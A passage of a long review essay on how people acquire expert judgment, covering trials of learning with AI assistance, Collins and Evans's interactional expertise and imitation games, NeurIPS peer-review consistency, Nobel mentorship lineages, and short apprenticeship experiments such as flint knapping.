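| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
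| Had it find or check errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The first and fourth groups both let the AI write the code, but one of them then tried to understand it. Effort alone didn't help; people who typed out the AI's code by hand learned no more than people who pasted it.

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that shows how misleading such comparisons can be. People solved fraction problems with or without AI and then did three more unaided. In the second experiment, those who had asked the AI for answers got 65% right at the end, against 76% for those who had asked for hints. But people who were offered the AI and said they hadn't used it got 89%, while the control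 group, which had no AI, got 77%. Ignoring the AI is unlikely to have taught anyone fractions, so the people who ignored it were probably better or more motivated to begin with.

The fair comparison in that larger experiment is between everyone offered AI, who scored 71%, and the control group, who scored 77%. The first experiment found a much bigger gap, 57% against 74%, but it dropped people who solved too few of the early problems. Weak solvers in the AI group could avoid being dropped by copying answers, an option the control group didn't have. The larger experiment fixed this, and the gap shrank. It also did not confirm that the AI group as a whole gave up more often.

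### Why the trials disagree

In some trials, AI has helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later, although the second difference could be due to chance. Across 14 other experiments, Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations.

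How long students worked explains part of the disagreement. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with AI worked about as long as those without it, but spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), by contrast, students with AI finished the third task in about half the time. They got higher marks for their code but remembered less, both immediately and 48 hours later. The gap didn't grow in between, so they had learned less in the first place rather than forgotten faster.

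The design of the tool also matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a randomized trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but then did 17% worse on an exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores even more and caused no detectable loss on the exam.

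What the learner already knows may matter most for judgment. Autor and colleagues gave some of 133 patent lawyers an AI tool for three months, then tested them all without it. The newsletter The Signal reports that the lawyers who had used the tool did 0.32 standard deviations better than the others. Senior lawyers accounted for most of the lasting gain, while juniors had more good results and more poor ones. In Okumura's study, too, the doctors who improved were already good at finding adenomas. Unlike beginners, experts can compare a tool's suggestion with what they would have done themselves.

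The lawyers' trial lasted months, but most of the other trials covered an hour or less of learning and ended with a quiz. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is reducing skill across the population, because the companies with data on millions of users don't test what those users can do alone.

### When the lost skill doesn't matter

Perhaps these people have lost only skills that they no longer need. Accountants once did long calculations by hand, and Shen and Tamkin point out that accounting software let them spend that time on better bookkeeping and tax strategies. Clients are no worse off if their accountant can no longer add up a long column quickly, because the software adds correctly and practice at addition never taught anyone tax strategy. Shen and Tamkin also left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because people can easily correct syntax mistakes with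 an AI query or a web search.

The same may be true of spotting adenomas unaided. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes a large American analysis in which patients examined with AI had nearly half the previous rate of interval cancers, which appear between scheduled examinations. Other improvements in care may have contributed. But if the AI prevents that many cancers and is always switched on, patients should accept some loss of unaided skill.

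The argument is weaker where people need the old skill to notice or cope with the tool's failures. Beane's thesis describes surgical teams that sometimes had to use a badly maintained robot. Their patients did as well as others because the staff worked around the robot's faults. Fan raises a further difficulty. When earlier machines took over simple mental work, schools moved on to teaching harder work, but students now hand much of that to machines too.

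Most of the trials can't show whether judgment has suffered, because they take the tool away before testing people. Somebody who does badly without the tool may still use it wisely. A better test would randomly assign juniors to spend a year doing the basic work either themselves or with AI. Both groups would then use the AI on cases where it was sometimes wrong, and decide which answers to trust, what to check and when to abandon the approach. If the group trained with AI did as well as the other, it would have lost only routine skill. If it accepted more bad answers or rejected more good ones, it would have lost judgment. The patent-lawyer trial did part of this. Its tasks included criticising existing drafts, with and without AI, according to AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*.

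### Who will supervise research?

Research supervisors use this kind of judgment every day when they notice that a graph fits the theory suspiciously well, ask for the check that would expose a fault, or sometimes doubt a result before they can say why. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, accepts that scientists who lead research groups will still need deep expertise when AI does the routine work, but warns that people build this expertise by struggling through such work.

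So far, supervisors have learned by doing research as students and having somebody show them their mistakes. Nobody knows how to train a supervisor without that stage, but it may not be necessary, since universities have had little reason to try anything else. A course in finding the faults in AI-written research might work, and students could see far more examples in a year than they could produce themselves. AI may also become good enough at checking research that laboratories need fewer supervisors. But if a laboratory stops training students and this proves to be a mistake, it will wait years for replacements. Nuclear weapons designers estimated that it could take up to ten years to train a newcomer fully.

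An easier precaution is to have students attempt an analysis before they see the AI's version. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) suggests building tools that encourage this. In its experiment with logic puzzles, people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and people asked for more help when it cost them less. Making students try first also slows the project down, so a supervisor with a deadline has a reason to skip it, much the same reason a surgeon has to keep control of the robot.

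## Can people judge technical work that they cannot do?

If AI does most of a laboratory's research, its future supervisors may know the work mainly from discussing it. Many people already judge technical work they can't do. The director of a large scientific project chooses between instruments that other people will build, and funders and regulators rule on designs they could not have produced.

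People who judge technical work they cannot do need what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call *interactional expertise*, the ability to discuss a field as its practitioners do without being able to do the work. Collins and Evans distinguish it from *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) argues that people acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners, usually for years.

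Collins acquired his expertise among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time. He began interviewing them in 1972, and for about ten years from the mid-1990s he went to nearly every conference they held. By the late 1990s he could discuss technical problems with them, though he could not do the calculations or help build the detectors.

Reading a field's papers isn't enough to judge its technical work, because practitioners ignore some respectable-looking papers and an outsider can't tell which. As president of South Africa, Thabo Mbeki read some papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT and barred public hospitals from using it to stop mothers passing HIV to their babies. In a study listed in Cardiff University's *Publications*, Martin Weinel concluded that Mbeki had treated the claims of a few mavericks as a serious contribution to the debate,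 with tragic consequences for tens of thousands of babies.

Collins (2016) writes in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that managers and committees rely heavily on interactional expertise. The technical committees he watched, including some at America's National Science Foundation, discussed other people's results and did no experiments or calculations themselves. Peer reviewers, too, have rarely used the exact methods they are judging. But most of these people have practised some science. Collins and Gary Sanders examined how two directors of large projects made decisions, and concluded that the directors also drew on experience from other fields. Their success therefore doesn't show that talk alone is enough to judge technical work.

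### The imitation game

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with a game adapted from Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to some group, such as blind people, sends written questions to two hidden players. One player is also blind and answers honestly, while the other is sighted and pretends to be blind. The judge then decides who is pretending. If judges do no better than guessing, the pretenders have passed.

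Judges might also fail to spot pretenders because they ask bad questions, so the researchers run the game with the roles reversed as a control. In experiments published in 2006, judges could pick out people who pretended to have perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it, but not colour-blind people who pretended to see colours normally. Collins and Evans had expected this, because colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, while most people seldom talk to anyone with perfect pitch. In a later experiment, blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time, and sighted people passed as blind 13% of the time.

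Collins also took the test himself, and *Nature* reported the result in 2006. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist in the field answered by email. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. In an interview for Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*, Collins said some questions were new to him and that he had worked out the answers.

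The rules helped Collins, however. They banned mathematical and personal questions, and the organisers edited out obvious signs of style. The judges also compared him with only one physicist, who may have answered badly.

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a later repeat with more people, an account that is also a chapter of his book *Gravity's Kiss*. By then Collins was going to only about one meeting a year. He answered eight questions, including one about how ten times more laser power would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. Three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work answered the same questions. Markers, who were not told who had written each answer, gave it 1 to 4 points, for a maximum total of 32.

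| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

The specialists rated Collins almost as highly as they rated one another, and well above the astronomers. The social scientists who did not know the subject gave everyone similar marks, so they could not tell who was an expert.

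Two physicists from another university marked the answers afterwards. One hardly distinguished between the groups. The other gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and Collins 19, about the same as the outsiders. This puzzled Collins, who wondered whether his writing style had affected his score. Perhaps this marker noticed a lack of physics that the specialists missed because the phrases were familiar to them, but one marker's scores are too little evidence to be sure.

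The repeat also showed that some of Collins's knowledge was out of date. He thought the main reason to build a detector underground was to escape the changes in gravity that occur when wind alters the density of the air, so he believed the physicists had answered this question wrongly. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. A grant reviewer with the same outdated knowledge might have marked down applicants who gave the current answer.

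### Does fluency bring judgment?

The marks Collins gave are better evidence of his judgment than the answers he wrote. Excluding his own answers, he ranked the groups in the same order as the specialists did, with larger gaps between them. So he could recognise a good answer when comparing specialists with outsiders, but a reviewer usually has to choose between specialists, some of whom have made a mistake. When he reviewed the low marks he gave the physicists, he attributed one to carelessness and two others to gaps in his own understanding.

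An argument he had in 2000 is closer to what a reviewer does. Barry Barish was director of LIGO, which was building gravitational-wave detectors with arms 4 kilometres long. A passing wave changes an arm of length $L$ by a tiny amount $\Delta L$, and its strength is

$$h = \frac{\Delta L}{L}.$$

If noise hides any change in arm length smaller than $\Delta L$, a longer arm can detect a weaker gravitational wave. Barish argued that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise to about the required level, and that arms a hundred times as long would provide the remaining sensitivity.

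Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large version would need to get more light into the detector. It had not. Barish agreed that power recycling could add new noise, but he saw this as a matter of hard engineering rather than a fundamental obstacle.

Collins had found a real gap in the argument, though he drew on the doubts of a disaffected LIGO scientist. He couldn't show that the extra noise would be serious. As Collins and Evans recount, he later wrote that interactional expertise is almost never enough for this kind of decision. A funder could use someone like Collins to ask awkward questions, but would still need a practitioner to judge the answers.

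*Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, objects to the ban on mathematics. An experimenter in the field told the reviewer that mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer would rather have a paper on gravitational waves refereed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist fluent in the field's language, because the physicist has handled instruments and data. The astronomers' low scores in the repeat test count only partly against this, since an astronomer who doesn't know why specialists want to build underground may still notice a bad calculation that Collins could not follow. Neither test asked anyone to find a fault in a design.

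### Do people have to do something to understand it?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from 1967 that computers could not have human-like intelligence without bodies, because people understand the world by moving around in it. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind and severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Dreyfus and another philosopher, Evan Selinger, answered that even she had a body with a front and a back, and could build on that.

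Collins agrees that a community needs bodies, since nobody could have developed the language of tennis without playing it. But he thinks one person who has never played could learn to understand tennis by talking to players at length. He and Evans turned this into the *strong interactional hypothesis*: in a test that uses only language, nobody could tell a person with the fullest interactional expertise from a practitioner. They offer it as a bold guess for others to test. They have since accepted that it may fail for some people disabled from birth, because such disabilities can affect how the brain develops.

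Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, found evidence against it. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe their thoughts while crossing a street, once honestly and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges read the descriptions one at a time. Contrary to the earlier result, sighted judges could often tell when a blind person was pretending to be sighted. At the measured sensitivity, an unbiased judge would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Blind judges would spot sighted pretenders about 68% of the time, so blind people were at most slightly better at pretending.

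Arsal and colleagues suggest that sighted people can close their eyes to get some idea of blindness, while people blind from birth can't try out seeing. They also found that sighted professionals who teach blind people to get around did not judge significantly better than other sighted people, so working with a group may not be enough to learn how its members think.

The judges in this experiment could not ask questions, so it did not exactly repeat the earlier game. The earlier study was statistically weak because its analysis treated results as independent even though some people played several roles. A reviewer in American Scientist also objected to treating normal colour vision as an expertise. The objection is fair, and it limits what the experiments can show about engineering, because engineers have to solve problems as well as describe what they perceive.

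In *Social Studies of Science*, Ribeiro and Lima argue that how well people understand a job depends on how much of it they have seen and done. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, reply that seeing the work speeds up learning but isn't strictly necessary. Collins's own experience can't settle this, because he spent decades visiting laboratories as well as talking. The two sides also define understanding differently. Collins and Evans count only what conversation can test, so a skill that conversation never reveals isn't evidence against their view. Anyone training a reviewer can avoid the dispute by letting the reviewer watch the work as well as talk about it.

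### How often do experts agree?

All these tests treat the practitioners' verdict as the standard. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice checked how consistent such verdicts are. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who oversaw paper selection, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

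The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the committees disagreed about 203 of them, or 23%, and again on about half of the accepted papers. Two committees that each accepted a share $p$ of the papers at random would disagree on a share

$$2p(1-p).$$

With the actual acceptance rate of 22.7%, that is 35%. The reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

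Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed the people who had overseen the disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the replies, they said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a wrong proof or a faulty method that the other had missed. Better checking could reduce such misses, but differences of taste are harder to remove. Even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

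The committees agreed least about the best work. One chose 29 papers for a talk or other special notice and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Those choices also depended on how many people a paper might interest, not only on its quality.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of a reviewer's score is personal opinion. They split the score that reviewer $j$ gave to paper $i$ into three parts:

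$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the reviewers' shared opinion of paper $i$, $b_j$ is how generous reviewer $j$ generally is, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s personal opinion of paper $i$. With generosity removed, the shared opinion had a variance of 1.28 and the personal opinion 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation was personal.

This may understate the problem. If three reviewers form their opinions independently, averaging their scores cancels much of the personal part, and the two committees' averages should correlate at $1.28/(1.28+1.27/3)$, or about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. Reviewers who discuss a paper may persuade one another of a view that a different committee would not share.

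Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how often the papers had been cited. Among the accepted papers, the reviewers' scores had no detectable relation to citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak, at 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. However, citations measure influence better than soundness, and the accepted papers had all scored well, so their scores varied less and a relation was harder to detect. Still, one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

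People who claim to recognise good research, including those who fund AI alignment work, should expect others to ask for a long record of judgments made before the results were known, because a few successes could easily be luck. The approval of other experts isn't enough either, since people can agree without judging quality well. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that simply counted each paper's references would agree perfectly. Disagreeing with an expert doesn't show that an outsider has independent judgment, because the outsider may only be siding with another expert.

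Cortes and Lawrence recommend scoring rigour, clarity, originality and significance separately, so that a reviewer who doubts a paper's importance doesn't also mark down its proofs. But they warn against trying to remove personal opinion altogether. Reviewers will always make some mistakes, and if they all make the same ones, an unusual kind of paper will be rejected everywhere. When reviewers disagree, the authors can resubmit such a paper and may find someone who sees its value.

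## Do eminent scientists pass on their standards or pick the best students?

Nobel prize winners come disproportionately from the laboratories of earlier winners. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman documented this in *Scientific Elite* (1977), a study of American science laureates from 1907 to 1972. Of 92 laureates, 48 had worked as students or assistants under older laureates. The physicist Ernest Rutherford mentored 11 prizewinners.

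Zuckerman interviewed 41 of the 56 laureates then living in the United States. When they described what they had gained from their teachers, they talked about standards of work and about learning which problems were worth attacking, and seldom mentioned facts. One who had worked with the physicist Ernest Lawrence said there were always people around who knew more than Lawrence did.

Hans Krebs, a biochemist who won the prize in 1953, gave a similar account of his own career in *Nature* in 1967. He had trained under Otto Warburg, who trained under Emil Fischer, who trained under Adolf von Baeyer, and all four were laureates. The line went back through August Kekulé, Justus von Liebig and Joseph Gay-Lussac to Claude Berthollet, who was born in 1748. Krebs thought that distinguished teachers teach high standards above all. He argued that people measure themselves by comparison, so a young scientist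 with nobody outstanding nearby can easily come to think their own work is excellent.

This fits Polanyi's view that apprentices absorb a master's rules by imitation. But Zuckerman interviewed only winners. Other people worked in the same laboratories and presumably encountered the same standards, but never won. Without interviews with them, it is hard to know whether the standards made the difference.

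### One enormous family

In *The Nobel family*, Tol (2024) traced the academic ancestors of 727 laureates in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics, mostly through their doctoral supervisors, and found 696 of them in a single family tree. *Nature* did the same for winners up to 2023 and connected 702 of 736, according to MHIR Community Blog's *How To Win A Nobel* (2024). In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people*, the writer Erik Hoel used *Nature*'s count to defend the elite culture of science.

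The single tree is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Tol kept adding a laureate's ancestors until they joined the main family. The tree goes back 33 generations to Erasmus. The nearest common ancestor of 668 laureates is Emmanuel Stupanus, a seventeenth-century professor in Basel best known for opposing the use of empirical evidence in medicine, so it is very unlikely that they owe their prizes to his standards. Many ordinary chemists might also join the tree if somebody traced their ancestors as far back.

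Direct links between teacher and student are better evidence. Tol counted 360 pairs in which both won a Nobel Prize, but such counts depend on who is considered a student. Tol credits the physicist J. J. Thomson with training nine laureates, while the figure in *Nature* is eleven. Some laureates are also counted under more than one teacher. Christian de Duve, who won in 1974, told Web of Stories that he was one of three laureates trained by Hugo Theorell and one of six trained by the Coris.

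### What selection alone would produce

Suppose that 1,000 students want to become scientists. A hundred of them are strong, each with a 10% chance of eventually winning a prize, and the other 900 have a 0.1% chance each. Laureates take on 60 of the strong students and 40 of the rest, and teach them nothing. Their students' expected share of the prizes is

$$\frac{60\times 0.1+40\times 0.001}{100\times 0.1+900\times 0.001}=\frac{6.04}{10.9}\approx 55\%.$$

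Zuckerman's figure was 52%. In this example, a laureate's student is about 11 times as likely to win as anyone else, even though the laureates have taught their students nothing.

Now suppose laureates are worse at spotting talent but good at teaching. They take 41 strong students and 59 others, and double each student's chance of winning a prize. Their students again win about 55% of the prizes. So a count of prizewinning students can't show how much their teachers contributed. Mentorship programmes in AI safety face the same difficulty if they choose their participants and then point to how well they did.

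Selection also starts long before a laureate chooses students. Novosad, Asher and colleagues (2024) found that the average science laureate grew up in a household between the 87th and 90th percentiles of socioeconomic status.

Assigning students to supervisors at random would be the best way to separate the effect of training from that of selection. No university is likely to agree to that, since it could damage careers, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

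### Early students and late students

Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, used an online genealogy of mathematicians to test whether mentors who train many students have students who also train many. They studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. For comparison, they shuffled students among mentors many times by computer, keeping everyone's graduation date and number of students the same.

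Protégés of mentors who trained fewer than three students went on to train 37% more students than expected. When mentors trained ten or more, protégés from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29% more students than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer.

A mentor's fame is a poor explanation, because prolific mathematicians are usually better known at the end of their careers than at the beginning. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that busy mentors may spend less and less time on each student, in which case close contact matters. But they also suggest that students may do the selecting, with those who hope to train many people themselves seeking out rising mathematicians and less ambitious students going to established ones.

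A bigger limitation is that the measure is the number of students trained, and a mathematician can train many students without any of them, or the mentor, proving anything important. Still, mathematicians who train many students also tend to publish more, and are more often members of the National Academy of Sciences, an honorary society of leading American scientists.

### Mentors who had not won yet

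Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to compare students who were equally good to begin with. They used the records of 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They put mentors into groups of six who were similar on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Ma and colleagues assumed that mentors with similar records attract similar students, and they included the future prizewinners' students only if they graduated before the prize.

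These students were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves as the other mentors' students. After adjusting for other differences, Ma and colleagues found that they were 2.1 times as likely to win a prize, 1.4 times as likely to be elected to the Academy and 1.5 times as likely to become a "superstar" (someone with a prize, membership of the Academy and citations in the top quarter of the field). Their summary gives a range of two to four times, which is more than the adjusted results support.

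Some evidence suggests that future prizewinners didn't simply pick the best students. Both groups of students found first jobs at universities of similar rank. For about ten years, the future prizewinners' students averaged 28 citations a year, against 37 for the other students, before overtaking them. If future prizewinners had just picked the most productive students, the advantage should have appeared sooner. But they may still have picked students whose talent took longer to show.

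The matching also relies on public records, but scientists often know whose work is exciting years before a prize committee does, and good students can ask them. Six mentors who looked the same in a database may therefore have looked quite different to applicants.

The adjustment also makes the result harder to interpret, because it compares students with similar citation records. If a future prizewinner's student is still more likely to win a prize, the student's work may be better than its citations suggest, or the committee may favour people with the right connections. The results for the Academy suggest that connections matter. Its members elect new members, and having a mentor who belonged to the Academy multiplied a student's odds of election by about 2.1, compared with 1.4 for having a future prizewinner as mentor.

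The most successful protégés worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. Ma and colleagues think mentors may have passed on tacit knowledge of how to choose a problem, frame a question and present a result, which students could use on new topics. That matches what laureates told Zuckerman. But the study did not measure tacit knowledge, and career length could produce the same pattern. Researchers who leave soon after a doctorate have usually written most of their papers with their supervisor, on the supervisor's topic, whereas a longer career gives them time to work on other topics with other people.

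### When the Nazis dismissed the professors

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered universities to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" staff. Within two years German mathematics lost 41 of its 224 professors. Those 41 had produced nearly half of the field's recent work, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the dismissals as a natural experiment, since the government did not choose its victims by how promising their students were. The study covers 690 people who took doctorates in mathematics in Germany between 1923 and 1938. Waldinger compared how students' results changed in departments that lost good professors with how they changed elsewhere, and from this estimated the effect of having a better faculty:

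| Outcome for the student | Average | Gain from a faculty one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points |
| Had at least one lifetime citation | 30% | 16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11 | 6.3 |

Each gain is more than half the average, which is large for a group as select as doctoral students of mathematics. Of the four main studies, this one gives the best evidence that students gain something from eminent scientists beyond being chosen by them.

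Waldinger measured the average quality of a whole department, so the main results don't isolate the effect of the student's own supervisor. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that the students who suffered most had highly cited supervisors. That suggests the supervisor mattered, but these students lost more than teaching. Some lost their supervisor halfway through a dissertation, along with an influential letter of recommendation. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated and could do little for a student looking for a post in Germany.

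Selection may also have become a problem again, because strong students had less reason to go to Göttingen after 1933. Waldinger found that leaving out Jewish students did not change the results, so their choices don't explain the findings, though other students' choices still might.

Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that losing good colleagues in their department did not make the remaining professors less productive. If the departments had mainly lost money or equipment, the professors' productivity should have fallen too. The students seem to have lost something people need early in a career. It may have been training, but it may also have been contacts, which established professors already had outside their university.

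### Ideas, money or a good word

An eminent supervisor may teach a student technical skills and set higher standards. The supervisor may also have large grants, a reputation that makes editors read the student's papers more kindly, and the right to nominate people for prizes. All of these help a career, but only the skills and standards improve the student's judgment.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, tried to separate ideas from influence by studying what happened when an eminent scientist died. They found 112 leading life scientists who had died suddenly, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. They compared these scientists' coauthors (5,267 pairings) with similar coauthors of scientists who had not died. After a death, the coauthors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

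The losses were larger among coauthors of highly cited scientists, and reached about 12% among those who worked on the most closely related topics. Coauthors did not lose more when the scientist who died was especially well funded or had close links to the panels that award federal health research grants, as they should have if the scientists had mainly provided access to money. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas, though they could not rule out that some of the dead scientists had influenced journal editors on the coauthors' behalf.

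These coauthors held faculty posts, so the study is only indirect evidence about apprentices. It does include some former trainees, who lost no more than other coauthors when their mentor died, and perhaps less, though that difference could be chance. If mentors helped mainly by using their influence, their deaths should have hurt these trainees seriously. The trainees may have already absorbed their mentor's standards, but the result would look the same if they had never gained much from the mentor.

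Every living economics laureate may nominate people for the prize, but the committee's deliberations stay confidential for 50 years. In *Nobel begets Nobel in economics*, Tol (2023) therefore used indirect evidence. He listed economists whose work was good enough for the prize and looked at which of them won. Candidates were more likely to win if one of their students or fellow students had already won, but less likely if a professor of theirs was a laureate. The result for professors, which seems to count against favouritism, is fragile. Candidates with a laureate for a professor often have laureates as fellow students too, and when Tol left fellow students out of the analysis, the effect of professors became positive and too small to distinguish from chance. The list also includes only people who were already serious candidates, and as LSE's *Nobel dynasties* (2024) notes, a laureate professor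 presumably improves a person's chance of being considered at all.

Some students won the economics prize before their professors did. Paul Samuelson won before Wassily Leontief, and John Hicks before Friedrich Hayek. Tol suggests that a prize renews interest in the earlier work behind it. The student's prize may therefore have helped the professor win, yet the family tree shows the pair as one laureate who trained another.

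Connections only partly explain who wins prizes. Kellogg Insight reports a 2025 study by Chaolin Tian and colleagues in which prizewinners did more novel work than other scientists, both before and after the prize.

None of these studies measured standards directly. To do that, researchers could ask new students and their future supervisors to rank the same set of research proposals, then repeat the exercise with new proposals a few years later. If the students' rankings had moved closer to their own supervisor's than to other supervisors', they would have picked up that supervisor's taste. The researchers would then have to wait and see which proposals led to good work, because students can also learn bad taste.

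### What a lineage costs

Mentors are not always good judges of what they should pass on. Ma and colleagues cite a 1981 study in which 62 highly productive academics overwhelmingly named as their most successful protégés those whose careers were most like their own. Yet in Ma and colleagues' own data, the protégés who did best had moved away from their mentor's topics. A mentor who mistakes resemblance for quality will encourage the wrong students, and a student who wants the mentor's approval has a reason to overlook the same things the mentor does.

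A successful group can also keep other people out of its subject. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. According to PBS's piece of the same name, the dead scientists' collaborators published about 40% fewer articles in those subfields afterwards, while articles by outsiders rose by 8% on average. Within five years the outsiders had made up the whole shortfall. Many of them were new to the subfield, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

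Few of the dead scientists had been journal editors, so they probably had not kept the newcomers out by rejecting their papers. Outsiders may have seen little point in challenging a famous scientist in that scientist's own field. As a result, some good papers seem to have come later than they could have, or not at all, although the collaborators may also have been doing useful work that ended when the scientist died.

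Training under more than one person is a possible remedy. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Those with several doctoral supervisors trained more students than those with one. Scientists whose supervisors came from different intellectual backgrounds were more likely to train either many students or none. *Exploring the identity development of the budding neuroscientist at postgraduate level* describes a 2018 study of nearly 19,000 researchers, in which those who combined ideas from a doctoral mentor and a later one tended to be more successful.

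Stronger students may find it easier to attract a second mentor, so these studies have the same selection problem as the rest. But a second mentor lets the student see which of the first mentor's habits another good scientist does without, which a single mentor cannot do, however eminent.

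## Can instructions or examples replace working beside an expert?

Researchers can randomly assign people to different ways of learning a small skill, whereas no university will randomly assign doctoral students to supervisors. Such experiments separate parts of an apprenticeship that usually occur together, such as seeing the finished work, watching someone do it, hearing an explanation and being corrected. However, the experiments are short and the learners are beginners.

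### Five minutes with a flint

Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental Evidence for the Co-Evolution of Hominin Tool-Making Teaching and Language*, taught 184 students to strike sharp flakes from a lump of flint, as early humans did 2.5 million years ago. Each student had five minutes to learn, then made as many good flakes as possible from a new lump, and in most groups then taught the next student in a chain. A trained experimenter taught the first. Everyone had a flint and a hammerstone to practise with, and each group had whatever the previous group had, plus something more:

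| What the group added | Result, compared with seeing only finished flakes |
|---|---|
| Watching the tutor work | No clear improvement |
| A tutor who could slow down, turn to give a better view and adjust the learner's grip | More of the flakes were usable, but little else clearly improved |
| Gestures | A blow was twice as likely to produce a usable flake |
| Speech | A blow was four times as likely to produce a usable flake, and the total quality of the flakes nearly doubled |

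Five minutes of watching taught these students almost nothing, although Polanyi thought that apprentices absorb a craft by watching and copying. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the blow is too quick for a beginner to see exactly where it lands and at what angle. A tutor can solve that problem by pointing to the right spot and using a term such as "platform angle" to tell the learner what to look for.

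The experiment doesn't show that words can replace a tutor. Students in the speech group could also watch, ask questions and have their grip corrected, and no group learned from words alone.

The benefit of teaching also shrank as it passed down the chain, and after several steps, students who could talk did little better than students who had seen only finished flakes. Students' advice became less accurate with each step. They soon stopped passing on the points about angles and ridges, while the advice about the edge of the flint lasted longer. People who have just learned something may do it reasonably well and still teach it poorly.

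Finished objects are more helpful to learners when they show how they were made. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (2015) describes a basket-making experiment in which teaching was useful but not essential. Beginners can see the weave by looking at a finished basket, but they can't tell from a stone flake how to hold the stone.

### A faster wheel

For some tasks, a record of earlier attempts is enough. Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment in 2019 in which people in Lille tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by moving four weights along its spokes. If a balanced wheel of mass $m$ rolls on an axle of radius $r$ down a slope of angle $\theta$, its acceleration is

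$$a = \frac{g\sin\theta}{1 + I/(mr^2)}.$$

The moment of inertia is smaller when the weights are closer to the centre, so moving them inwards speeds up the wheel. Placing them slightly off balance can also give it a better start, so the best setting is a compromise.

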